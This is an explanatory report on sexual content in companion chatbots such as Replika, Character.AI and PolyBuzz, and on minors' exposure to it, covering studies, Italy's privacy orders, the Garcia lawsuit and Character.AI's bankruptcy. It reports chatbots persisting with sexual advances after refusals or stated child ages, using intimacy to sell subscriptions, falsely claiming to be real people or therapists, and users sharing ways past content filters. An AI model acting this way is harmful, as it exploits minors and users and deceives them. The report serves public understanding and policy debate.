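# Sexual content in AI companion and character chatbots, and minors' exposure to it

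## How companion chatbots produce sexual content, and what is known about minors' exposure

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to mainly for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance. It runs on a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which generates text by predicting what is likely to come next. The market has grown fast. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025. Some users want company or a story, while others want erotic role-play, a sexual scene that the user and chatbot write together in turns. People wrote such scenes with each other on internet forums long before chatbots could, and many adults see no reason to stop. But children also use these services, as do adults who never asked for anything sexual.

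The services differ in who writes the characters and where users find them. Replika gives each user a single companion, which the user names and customises. Character.AI is a platform where users write characters for other people to talk to. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has more than 20 million active users and 18 million characters. Meta AI places its personas inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so a teenager can come across one without installing anything new.

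### From persona to reply

To create a character on Character.AI, a user fills in a short form. The user must supply a name and a greeting, and may add a tagline, a description and a longer definition. This text is the persona that the language model is instructed to play.

When a user sends a message, the service assembles one long text. It typically contains the company's own instructions, the persona, as much of the earlier conversation as fits, and the new message. The model then computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. For a reply made of the pieces w₁ to wₙ:

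P(w₁, …, wₙ | I, C, H) = ∏ P(wᵢ | I, C, H, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here I stands for the instructions, C for the persona and H for the conversation so far. A flirtatious persona makes flirtatious replies more likely, even after a neutral message. Each flirtatious reply becomes part of H and makes another more likely, which is one way a harmless story can drift toward sexual content. Developers also train their models to refuse certain content, but because this training works through the same probabilities, it makes a refusal more likely without guaranteeing it. The same message can get a mild reply one time and a sexual one the next.

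Most services add a content filter, software that blocks or replaces messages it classes as breaking the rules. Kieserman and colleagues found a basic keyword check on the form where creators write their characters, but it worked unevenly. They reported a character whose description called it a paedophile and found it still online several months later. Users complained that chat filters cut replies off midway, which suggests that the filters check text as it appears. Some users said the filter blocked cuddling, while others posted screenshots of explicit exchanges that had passed it.

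A chatbot writes each reply after the user's message arrives, so no one can review a sexual reply in advance the way a film board reviews a finished film. A chatbot company can inspect the persona and test the model on sample conversations, but these checks only indicate what the model will probably write. The filter checks the actual reply, but it also makes mistakes.

In a hypothetical case, a creator writes a persona called Adrian, a charming musician with a crush on whoever is talking to him. A user chats with Adrian about songs for forty messages and then mentions being 14. The persona and its greeting make a romantic reply more likely, while the stated age and the model's safety training make it less likely. Which influence is stronger depends on details the user never sees. The company's instructions may or may not mention minors. Because people often speak as a character in role-play,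 the model may treat "14" as part of the story. A keyword filter is little help, since an affectionate reply may contain no forbidden word and be inappropriate only because of an age stated in another message. If the service trims old messages to save computing costs, the age may drop out of the text the model receives fifty messages later, while the service inserts the persona again every time. A more reliable design would detect the age once, mark the account as a minor's, and permanently remove the romance from the persona.

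In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' accounts of companion chatbots, one user said the sexual language continued after they told a chatbot, in the middle of a role-play, that they were underage.

### How sexual content reaches a user

When companion chatbots produce sexual content, the user has often asked for it. Kieserman and colleagues found Character.AI users on Reddit sharing techniques for getting explicit scenes past the filter and congratulating those who managed it.

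In other cases the chatbot introduces the sexual content. A character's greeting appears before the user types anything, so its creator can write a flirtatious opening. Reddit users also described chatbots that turned sexual without prompting, including in family role-play between parents and children. One user posted a coercive scene with a warning for survivors of sexual assault. The same model may serve adults who want erotic role-play and adults who want a detective story, with only the text to indicate which they want.

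Some apps also sell sexual content. Replika used to offer sexual images to paying users. Rauh and colleagues found that Replika, Linky and Paradot track the "relationship" in levels, and that reaching higher levels unlocks features such as more "intimacy" with the character. Linky and HiWaifu showed sexualised material on the first screen, whether or not the user had looked for it. Linky also sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and users had to change at least four settings on two screens to turn them off.

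Children can also find companion chatbots through advertisements or app stores. Software generates Google Play's age ratings for each region from a standard questionnaire. *QwenSafe* (2026), a study of app ratings, notes that developers can misrepresent what their apps contain and that ratings differ between platforms. According to *Age Matters* (2026), poorly tuned ad delivery can show content to the wrong age group.

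In the first week of December 2026, a California mother filed a lawsuit in Los Angeles alleging a failure at nearly every step of that path (Barmann, 2026, *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured*). She alleges that YouTube showed her nine-year-old daughter an advertisement for PolyBuzz, a companion app with over 50 million downloads on Google Play, although the girl's account was associated with a child under 13. Google Play marks the app for users 17 and over. The girl allegedly downloaded it without seeing any message about age, and indicated early in the chat that she was under 13. The chatbot, posing as a classmate, then allegedly described sexual acts with her.

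The mother is suing Google and the app's maker, Cloud Whale Interactive Technology. She claims negligence, a breach of California's chatbot law, and product liability, which holds a maker responsible for harm from a defective product or a missing warning. Neither company had commented when Barmann wrote, and no court has yet tested the allegations. PolyBuzz has a teen mode that nobody can switch off once it is on, but someone has to switch it on first.

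### Age gates and age assurance

An age gate asks users their age without checking the answer, so it stops only children who answer truthfully. Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025) reports that young people easily get past self-reported age checks on companion platforms that claim to admit only adults. Underage use is common across the internet. In Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), a child-protection nonprofit's survey of 1,000 people aged 9 to 17, nearly half had used a site or app before reaching its minimum age. An age gate may also be missing from some versions of a service. Barmann cites a review by the parenting website Bright Canary, which found that PolyBuzz had an age check in its mobile app but not in its web version.

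Age assurance covers any method that checks or estimates age. Checking an identity document is the most reliable method, but a child can borrow a parent's, some adults have none, and the check leaves someone with a record that could link a legal name to sexual conversations. A face scan doesn't require a name, but it estimates age from appearance, and a 17-year-old looks much like an 18-year-old. Predicting age from behaviour requires no extra step from the user, but the first conversations take place before there is enough behaviour to make a prediction. It can also mistake adults who role-play as students for minors, and Kieserman and colleagues found that 20% of the most popular Character.AI characters had a school setting.

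All methods that estimate age trade off missing minors against wrongly blocking adults. Suppose a hypothetical service has 1,000 users, of whom 200 are minors, and its method catches 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 10% of the adults. It blocks 180 minors, misses 20, and locks out 80 adults. A stricter threshold would miss fewer minors but lock out more adults. How many adults a service may fairly inconvenience for each child it protects is a value judgment, which better software can make easier but not eliminate.

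*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* reports that some users accepted limits on sexual material for younger people but objected to total bans, because teenagers also use these apps for comfort and creative writing. Others worried about how age checks would affect their privacy.

### What researchers have measured

There is better evidence about what the services offer than about what children receive. Kieserman and colleagues collected the creator-written text of 5,761,412 Character.AI characters between April and August 2025, then analysed 1,468 of the most popular and 1,000 drawn at random. Among the popular characters, 63% set up an intimate relationship with the user, ranging from a spouse to a secret crush, and 22% involved violence or abuse. Few characters had a stated age. Of the popular ones that did, 21% included someone aged 13 to 17, or about 5% of all the popular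 characters. These texts show what creators intended, but not what the chatbots went on to write.

To study users' experience, the same team read 2,078 Reddit posts and found complaints about unwanted sexual content and, far more often, complaints that there was too little of it. This is the study's best evidence that many people want such material and resent the filters, and it should be considered in any argument about restricting adults' access. It is weak evidence of how common these views are among all users, because people who post in Character.AI forums are its enthusiasts, and some of them seem to be of school age.

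Rauh and colleagues studied five whole companion apps. In November 2025, one researcher followed a fixed script on each, from sign-up to a paid subscription, and team members annotated the recordings. They made 32 annotations of objectification or erotica: 24 in Linky, four in Paradot, two each in HiWaifu and Nomi, and none in Replika. The Replika result shows that a new user can try a companion app without encountering sexual material, but not that Replika never produces it. The researcher sent only a few messages with mostly default settings, and the count covers everything on screen, so it doesn't show how the underlying model behaves after weeks of conversation. The team also didn't test how the apps treat a user who claims to be a child.

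Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) announced the best-known survey of teenagers' use, which the nonprofit ran among 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. It found that 72% had tried AI companions and 52% used them regularly, meaning a few times a month or more. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) notes that the survey counted ChatGPT and Claude as companions when teenagers used them as digital friends, so the 72% doesn't measure how many had Replika-style relationships. Of those who used companions, 34% had felt uncomfortable with something the chatbot said or did, but this figure doesn't separate sexual remarks from other causes of discomfort. The survey also predates Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors, which its lead author, Robb, dates to November 2025.

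Newer surveys include younger children, but their headline figures still don't isolate sexual content in chatbot conversations. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Two-thirds had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. Of the chatbot users, 17% said that an AI had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult. Hinduja and Patchin asked 3,466 teenagers about 13 kinds of harmful interaction, and Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, reports that 47.1% of chatbot users had experienced at least one. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 44% of teenagers had seen sexual material that they believed AI had made, but this figure covers images and video, not chat.

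Parents and teenagers also describe different problems. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 139 Reddit posts from parenting forums with 1,489 from teenagers' forums, written between January 2023 and July 2026. Parents raised sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk in 47% of posts, teenagers in 6%. Yet 25% of the teenagers' posts discussed romantic or sexual use, against 36% of the parents', so teenagers do talk about it but mostly do not call it a danger. The paper attributes the difference to visibility, because an explicit message stands out when a parent reads the log, while a child venting about a friend looks like any other chat. That seems right, and it also means the 47% cannot serve as a rate of minors' exposure, since parents post when they have found something. Some of the contrasts also rest on very few posts. For example, parents named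 PolyBuzz more often than teenagers did, but in only seven posts.

*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a record of behaviour. It analyses what 3,363 American children typed into AI apps between January and September 2025, as logged by the optional keyboard of a parental monitoring app. A language model, which the team checked against human coders, sorted the text by theme and found sexual role-play at least once for 544 children, or 16%. Those children did it on an average of nearly twelve days each, counting each app separately, though a few heavy users may account for much of that. Sexual role-play was more common among younger children, appearing in 11% to 19% of daily records for those under 12. Among 16- and 17-year-olds, sexual and romantic role-play each appeared in 8% or less. Some of the recorded ages are plainly wrong (eight users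 were recorded as one year old), and siblings or parents may have used a child's device.

Maheux and colleagues think that their figures are too low, since monitored children have reason to be careful and could turn the keyboard off. The figures could also be too high, because everyone in the sample already used AI apps and some parents may have bought the monitoring because they were already worried. The data leave out the chatbots inside Meta's apps and Snapchat. Most importantly, the keyboard captured only the child's half of the conversation, so the data don't show whether the child or the chatbot introduced the sexual content, or whether the chatbot refused.

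None of these studies estimates how often minors receive sexual content from chatbots. An estimate would require both sides of the conversations and reliable ages. The companies have the conversations, but those that rely on an age gate do not have reliable ages.

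## Replika: the removal of erotic role-play in 2023

For years, some Replika users complained that the chatbot made sexual advances they had not invited. In February 2023 its maker, the San Francisco company Luka, removed erotic role-play, and other users mourned a partner they felt they had lost.

### Romance as a paid feature

Luka released Replika in 2017, marketed it as "a companion who cares" and listed it in app stores under health and fitness. Users could choose a friend, sibling, mentor or romantic partner. Some of these settings cost money, and adult content required a subscription. The blog post *replika your money or your wife* (giovanh, 2023) cites founder and chief executive Eugenia Kuyda as saying that most subscribers had a romantic relationship with their Replika.

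The chatbot itself promoted the subscription. According to *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025), Luka enabled Replikas to send selfies in September 2022, though at first only female avatars could send erotic ones. Users described receiving a blurred picture that looked like a nude, followed by an offer to subscribe. One reviewer got such an offer by the seventh message of a first conversation, and the reason the chatbot gave was that it had missed them.

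Luka's advertisements also promoted flirting, role-play and provocative selfies. The examples in the paper ran in summer 2024, so they show that Luka was still advertising romance after the events of 2023, but not what it had promised earlier subscribers. Evidence of those earlier promises comes mainly from the reviews, one of which accused Luka of using sex to sell the app and then denying it.

### Complaints of unwanted advances

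Namvarpour and colleagues collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the US Google Play store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped 51,730 for length, because very short reviews lacked context and long ones cost more to classify. Software then classified 35,105 of the rest as negative. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment, meaning unwanted sexual behaviour that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. Human coders confirmed 800 of the flagged reviews.

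On a trial set of 500 reviews, the two coders agreed almost perfectly with each other, and GPT-3.5 agreed well with them. But in the full set, they checked only the reviews the model had flagged, and rejected 240 of them (23%). Nobody searched the other 34,065 negative reviews for complaints the model had missed.

The 800 complaints are a different share of the reviews at each stage:

| Reviews counted | Number | Share that the 800 make up |
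|---|---|---|
| All reviews collected | 154,315 | 0.52% |
| Reviews left after the length cut | 102,585 | 0.78% |
| Negative reviews | 35,105 | 2.28% |

None of these figures is the share of users who received unwanted advances, so the study is much better evidence of what went wrong than of how often it happened. Replika had more than 10 million registered users by October 2024, so most of them never wrote a Google Play review, and people with a grievance have more reason to write one. Users who put up with the advances or deleted the app without leaving a review aren't counted. The 0.52% figure also counts every discarded review as containing no complaint.

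About 40% of the 800 reviews were too vague to show what had happened. The most common specific complaint, in 22.1% of reviews, was that the chatbot persisted after the user had refused or objected. Users reported unwanted photos, or requests for their own photos, in 13.2% of reviews, and sexual content used to sell subscriptions in 11.6%. A review could fall into more than one category.

In 10.6% of the reviews, users had tried Replika's safety features without success. They had voted messages down, told the chatbot to stop or chosen a non-romantic setting, but the advances continued. One had picked the brother setting to prevent flirting. Some people who had paid for a romantic partner also complained that the chatbot went further than they wanted. A keyword check meant to protect the paid content stopped one user from mentioning a sexual problem they needed to talk about.

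Twenty-one reviewers, or 2.6%, identified themselves as minors, including one who claimed to be in elementary school. This is evidence that children were using the app, but it doesn't show how many. Reviewers didn't have to state their age, and children had a reason to hide theirs because the app was marked for people over 17.

The complaints peaked in December 2022, at 2.97% of that month's reviews, when Luka made erotic selfies available for male avatars. (The paper gives the date as December 2023 in one place, but its data end in October 2023 and its timeline shows December 2022.) Complaints fell sharply after Luka restricted sexual content. Given this timing, product decisions likely caused many of the advances, although complaints had already increased when Luka moved from scripted replies to language models.

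### The Italian order

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, Garante privacy, told Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. Because the authority regulates the use of personal data, not sexual content itself, it based its argument on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

The order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), drew on journalists' tests of the app and complaints in app store reviews. The authority found that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block users even when they said they were underage. It also found that the chatbot gave replies unsuited to a child's development. The app stores marked Replika for people over 17, but Luka's terms of service banned only children under 13 and admitted older minors with a parent's permission.

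Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as the person's consent or a contract that requires it. The authority reasoned that a contract could not justify using children's data, because Italian law does not let minors make contracts for services that take so much personal information. Luka's privacy policy was too vague to establish another basis. Since Luka could not tell children from adults, the authority applied the ban to the data of everyone in Italy.

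### The removal and its causes

Luka blocked Replika in Italy. In other countries, erotic role-play stopped working without an announcement. giovanh reports that conversations had begun triggering filters in January. On 12 February, Kuyda confirmed that the filters were "here to stay" and said they were necessary for a safe platform.

Namvarpour and colleagues present the removal as a response to the Italian order, which is a stronger link than the evidence supports. The order covered users in Italy and did not require Luka to remove erotic role-play anywhere. If giovanh's chronology is right, the filtering had started before the order. Kuyda told Reuters in March 2023 that neither the Italian decision nor investor pressure was behind the change, and that she wanted to set safety standards that allowed romance but nothing explicit.

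Yet when Luka asked the authority on 31 March to lift the ban, the company listed its new limits on sexual conversations among the measures it had taken. The order may have strengthened or hastened a decision Luka was already making, which seems more likely than either Kuyda's account or the claim that Italy forced the removal.

### Users' grief and the partial return

For users in long relationships, the filter meant that a companion that had been affectionate for months now turned them away. The Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* describes research by Rocha, who read several years of posts in Replika's Reddit forum, where users discussed coping with system updates. Replikas tend to pick up a user's slang, humour and even typos, which makes them feel more human.

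In *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (2026), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues treated the removal as a natural experiment, comparing forum posts from before and after it, and also ran controlled experiments. They reported in a 2024 version of the paper that the more users felt their companion had become someone else, the more they mourned it and the less they valued the new one. Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, cites the paper as evidence that major updates can be followed by more negative posts, talk of loss and a desire for the old version. The forum posts, like those about Character.AI, cannot show how common such grief was among all subscribers.

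Ru offers the possible explanation that people recognise a companion as the same individual by some features more than others, especially their shared history and the way it usually responds to them. If sexual intimacy was central to the relationship, removing it could make the companion feel like a stranger, while someone who mostly talked about work might barely notice. Ru developed this hypothesis mainly for robots that people will live with for years.

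In late March 2023 Kuyda restored erotic role-play for users who had joined before 1 February, but not for newer users. She acknowledged that its abrupt removal had hurt those existing users and said the only way to make up for their loss was to return their partners as they had been.

Restoring erotic role-play to users who had joined earlier repaired some relationships, but a joining date is a poor way to decide who should have sexual content because it depends on neither a user's age nor what they want. A consenting adult who joined in mid-February could not have erotic role-play, while a child who had joined in January, when Replika did not ask for an age, could qualify unless another check caught them. Rauh and colleagues' scripted test showed that by November 2025 a new user could sign up and buy a subscription without encountering sexual material.

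### The 2025 decision and fine

The authority suspended its ban in June 2023 on several conditions, including an age gate and a waiting period to stop rejected children from immediately entering a new birth date. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) ruled that, as of 2 February 2023, Luka had broken the GDPR by failing to specify its legal bases, publishing an inadequate privacy policy and not checking users' ages. Luka had told the authority that its mobile app had an age gate before the order, but the authority found no age check.

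The authority dropped the charge concerning minors' consent. It concluded that Luka did not have to identify a legal basis for processing minors' data, because Luka did not officially offer Replika to them. This weakens the contract argument of 2023 but doesn't eliminate it, since the authority still held that Luka should have checked whether its users were legally able to make a contract.

The newer age checks also had gaps. A child could sign up with a false birth date, correct it later in the profile and keep access. A user could get around the 24-hour waiting period by opening a private browser window and using another email address. If a user said they were under 18, the app only asked them to confirm that they were over 18. It asked nothing when a user gave less direct signs of their age.

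In its press release *AI* of 19 May 2025, the Garante put the fine at €5 million and announced a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model. The published decision omits the section on the fine because of a pending appeal.

### Two kinds of harm

Unwanted sexual content and the loss of wanted sexual content are both harms, but how serious each is depends on the person. A child who receives sexual messages has the strongest claim to protection. An adult who chose a chatbot as a friend and received sexual advances from it also has a claim, particularly if they came for help with anxiety and the chatbot ignored their refusals.

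Adults who want erotic role-play can reply that a private written scene with a chatbot need not involve anyone else. It matters a great deal to some users, and two women with histories of abuse told an interviewer that sex with their Replikas was the best they had ever had. Luka sold intimacy and benefited from the attachment, so it arguably owed subscribers notice and a way to prepare, even if it had no duty to offer the feature forever. Such strong attachment also gives the company power over its customers, and the blurred selfies suggest that Luka was willing to use that power.

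Replika could have protected adults who didn't want erotic role-play without removing it for those who did. Namvarpour and colleagues propose a standard of affirmative consent, which must be voluntary, informed, specific, easy to withdraw and not burdensome to give. They suggest limits that users set in advance and a safeword that always works. If sexual content were also off by default, users who wanted a brother could avoid it, and those who wanted a lover could turn it on. Minors are harder to protect, because a child can switch on a setting as easily as an adult can. Offering sexual content to consenting adults while protecting children therefore depends on age assurance.

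OpenAI planned to use age assurance in this way for ChatGPT. 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* reported that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced "erotica for verified adults", to begin that December. Altman said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) noted that OpenAI was already facing scrutiny over the chatbot's effects on its users when he made the announcement.

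OpenAI delayed the launch twice. At one point a spokesperson, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, still supported the principle but said other work had priority. The company had begun rolling out age prediction in January 2026, but the system got ages wrong more than 10% of the time, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). OpenAI worried that minors would reach the erotic content.

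In late March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely shelved its plan to allow erotic chats in ChatGPT after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that OpenAI also wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September 2026, the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

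## Character.AI: the Garcia case and the lawsuits that followed

Italy's regulator used privacy law against Replika. In the United States, parents sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, for damages. The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court that October.

### Garcia's complaint

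Garcia alleged that Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Some conversations became romantic and sexual. According to the complaint, he gave his age in chats and the chatbots started the sexual exchanges. Within months he felt he was in love with one character, grew withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) reports an allegation that a character kept bringing up suicide after Sewell had raised it. He exchanged affectionate messages with one character shortly before he died.

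In the opening of her complaint, included in the AI Incident Database's *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), Garcia accuses the company of deliberately building a "hypersexualized" product and marketing it to children. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for ages 12 and up. She objects to the app's design, which did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report harmful chats and had no setting to exclude indecent content. She also objects that the characters imitated human hesitation, that many insisted they were real people when asked, and that some claimed to be licensed therapists.

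Garcia also proposed safer designs, including warnings, parental controls, reporting tools and less human-like characters. She suggested charging everyone a subscription so that fewer children could get in. By her own account, this might not have kept Sewell out, because he paid $9.99 a month for the premium version.

Garcia sued the founders of Character Technologies, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with Google and its parent, Alphabet. The two men had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google, which declined to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and started Character Technologies, and Google later supplied it with computing power. In August 2024 Google licensed the startup's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both men. Garcia argued that all this made Google a co-creator of the Character.AI app.

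Character Technologies replied that it cared "deeply" about users' safety. The Independent reported that the company also pointed to protections it had announced the day Garcia sued. A Google spokesperson said Google had access to the startup's models but not to its products or data. In court, Google argued that it had not made or distributed the app.

### The May 2025 ruling

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let all but one of Garcia's claims continue. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim, so Conway heard no witnesses and made no finding about what had happened to Sewell.

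| Claim | What Garcia alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design (strict liability and negligence) | The app was unreasonably dangerous to children | Continued |
| Failure to warn | She would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the risks | Continued |
| Negligence per se (breaking a law meant to protect people) | Sexual exchanges broke a Florida law protecting children under 16 | Continued |
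| Deceptive and unfair practices | Characters claimed to be real people or licensed therapists | Continued |
| Unjust enrichment | The defendants unfairly profited from Sewell's fees and data | Continued |
| Wrongful death | The defendants' wrongs caused his death | Continued |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The defendants recklessly collected children's data and trained the model on it | Dismissed |

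The emotional distress claim failed because Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact and have held that sexually explicit comments alone are not enough. It also failed because the conduct was directed at Sewell and his mother was not present. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, had told Miller and Lennett that this claim was plausible and that the product liability claims, which Conway allowed to proceed, would be hard to win.

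The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller defend its customers' rights. But the company still had to show that its chatbots' output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but didn't explain why the comparison held. The Supreme Court had extended that protection because games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot.

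Conway also drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a person still makes an expressive choice after handing a decision to a language model. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". That left the question open, and the company could have returned with the better argument that people write Character.AI's personas and users write half of every scene. Garcia would likely have answered, as she had alleged in her complaint, that the characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data.

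Adults who want erotic role-play could more easily challenge a law restricting it if courts treated a chatbot's replies as protected speech. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, criticises Conway's analysis as cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and supported the company's request for permission to appeal immediately.

Whether the app was a product mattered because strict liability applies only to products. Under strict liability, a maker can be responsible for a defect even if it took reasonable care. Courts generally do not treat words or ideas as products, so a reader can't use product liability to sue over the plot of a novel. Conway therefore ruled that Character.AI was a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

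The line between design and content is hard to draw when the content is sexual. Garcia could argue that the app should have checked Sewell's age or let him exclude indecent material, but she could not use product liability to argue that a particular romantic message was defective. Yet the missing safeguards mattered because of the messages that reached him. Conway reasoned that the design defects had made the harmful conversations possible. At trial, the company could have argued that any harm came from the words rather than the design.

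Garcia's most direct claim about sexual content relied on Florida's Computer Pornography and Child Exploitation Prevention Act. The law forbids intentionally simulating sexual activity live over an internet service when the person responsible knows, or should know, that a child under 16 is watching. The company argued that Garcia had not described any simulated sexual activity. Conway found that neither side had properly argued whether written role-play counts, and let the claim proceed. The claim was probably one of the harder ones to win, because the wording fits a person performing on a webcam better than software generating text, and Garcia would also have had to prove intent.

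Google stayed in the case on the theories that it had supplied a component of the app and that it had knowingly helped Character Technologies cause harm. Conway thought Garcia's allegations about internal Google research on the dangers of its models could show knowledge, and that computing services tailored to the startup could count as substantial help. She let Garcia gather evidence on whether a Florida court had power over the two founders, who lived in California. Garcia had agreed to drop Alphabet as a defendant.

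The ruling encouraged other plaintiffs, but it did not bind other courts. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins like this could give "false hope" about how such cases would end.

### Other families' suits and the settlement

Two Texas families filed similar lawsuits in December 2024, and one alleged that a girl had encountered sexualised conversations on the app from the age of nine. In September 2025 the parents of a 13-year-old Colorado girl who had died by suicide also sued.

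In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle five cases in four states on undisclosed terms. Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026) describes all five as suits over suicides, but Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, which summarises the court filings, describes various injuries to underage users, including two suicides.

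Because the case settled, no jury decided whether Character.AI caused Sewell's death. Garcia relied partly on timing, since Sewell's mental health declined after he started using the app. His therapist, who didn't know about Character.AI, had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and believed social media was the cause. A jury would have had to decide whether the app started the decline, made it worse, or attracted a boy who was already struggling. Even a verdict for Garcia might not have shown how much the sexual content contributed, because she also attributed his death to the characters' messages about suicide and to his emotional dependence on the characters.

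### A test on children's accounts

In September 2025 two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, published a test of Character.AI in which adult researchers used accounts registered to children. The researchers spent 50 hours talking with 50 characters and logged 669 interactions that they considered harmful, an average of one every four and a half minutes. They classed 296 of these, or 44%, as grooming or sexual exploitation.

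Unlike Maheux and colleagues' keyboard data, the test includes the chatbots' replies. It is good evidence that registering as a minor did not reliably prevent sexual content, but it can't show how often real children received such content, because adults chose the characters and wrote the messages, and campaigners decided what counted as harmful. A child who chose other characters or wrote different messages could have had a very different experience over the same 50 hours.

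### The ban on open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025 Character Technologies announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It first limited their chat time, then removed the feature by 25 November. Minors could still use characters to make things like videos and stories. According to Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the company called the changes "extraordinary steps" and acknowledged that they were in many respects more conservative than its competitors' policies.

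The company combined its own age-estimation model with outside tools, including the identity-checking service Persona, to catch minors who had given a false age. This goes further than an age gate, but a child the model misclassifies as an adult can keep chatting.

For the minors Character.AI does identify, the ban removes far more than sexual content, ending conversations with a fictional detective as well as a fictional boyfriend. Teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* objected to this kind of total ban. But a rule that relied on each chatbot to respond properly to a stated age would have been unreliable, as the underage user in that study found.

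Instead of a total ban, Character.AI could have let minors talk only to characters it had checked and kept free of romance. That would have preserved some of what teenagers valued, though the company would still have had to keep long conversations from drifting into romance. It would not have dealt with emotional dependence, which was as central to Garcia's complaint as sex. A total ban is much easier to enforce, which was probably a strong reason for a company facing several lawsuits over children to choose it.

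### Kentucky's suit and the bankruptcy

The families' settlement did not cover claims by state governments. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026 under laws including its consumer protection act, alleging among other things that the company had exposed children to sexual content. A state can argue that a company misled the public about safety without proving that the app caused a particular death, so Kentucky could challenge some of the same design choices with less proof of causation.

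Kentucky's unredacted complaint became public in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), other states cited it for the company's own count of more than 21.6 million US accounts.

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts or sale. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (Character.AI Team, 2026) and said it would close the platform if it could not find a suitable buyer.

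Character.AI announced the results of its bankruptcy auction on 2 December (Character.AI Team, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). A new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for certain other assets, including a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property.

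As of 5 December, the court had not approved either sale. It planned to hold hearings on the sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both around the end of the month.

### Pending claims

Character Technologies is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, people with existing claims would generally have to seek payment from the bankrupt company, not the new owner, and would compete with other creditors for the company's money, including the proceeds of the sale.

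A bankruptcy filing also pauses most private lawsuits against the company. It does not normally stop a state from enforcing its consumer protection laws, though the state cannot collect a money judgment in the usual way. It also does not automatically protect other defendants, so a family that had not settled with Google could still pursue its claims against Google. The new owner would be responsible for its own conduct, so if it ran the app with the same defects and another child was harmed, that child's parents could sue it.

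### Children's and adults' chat records

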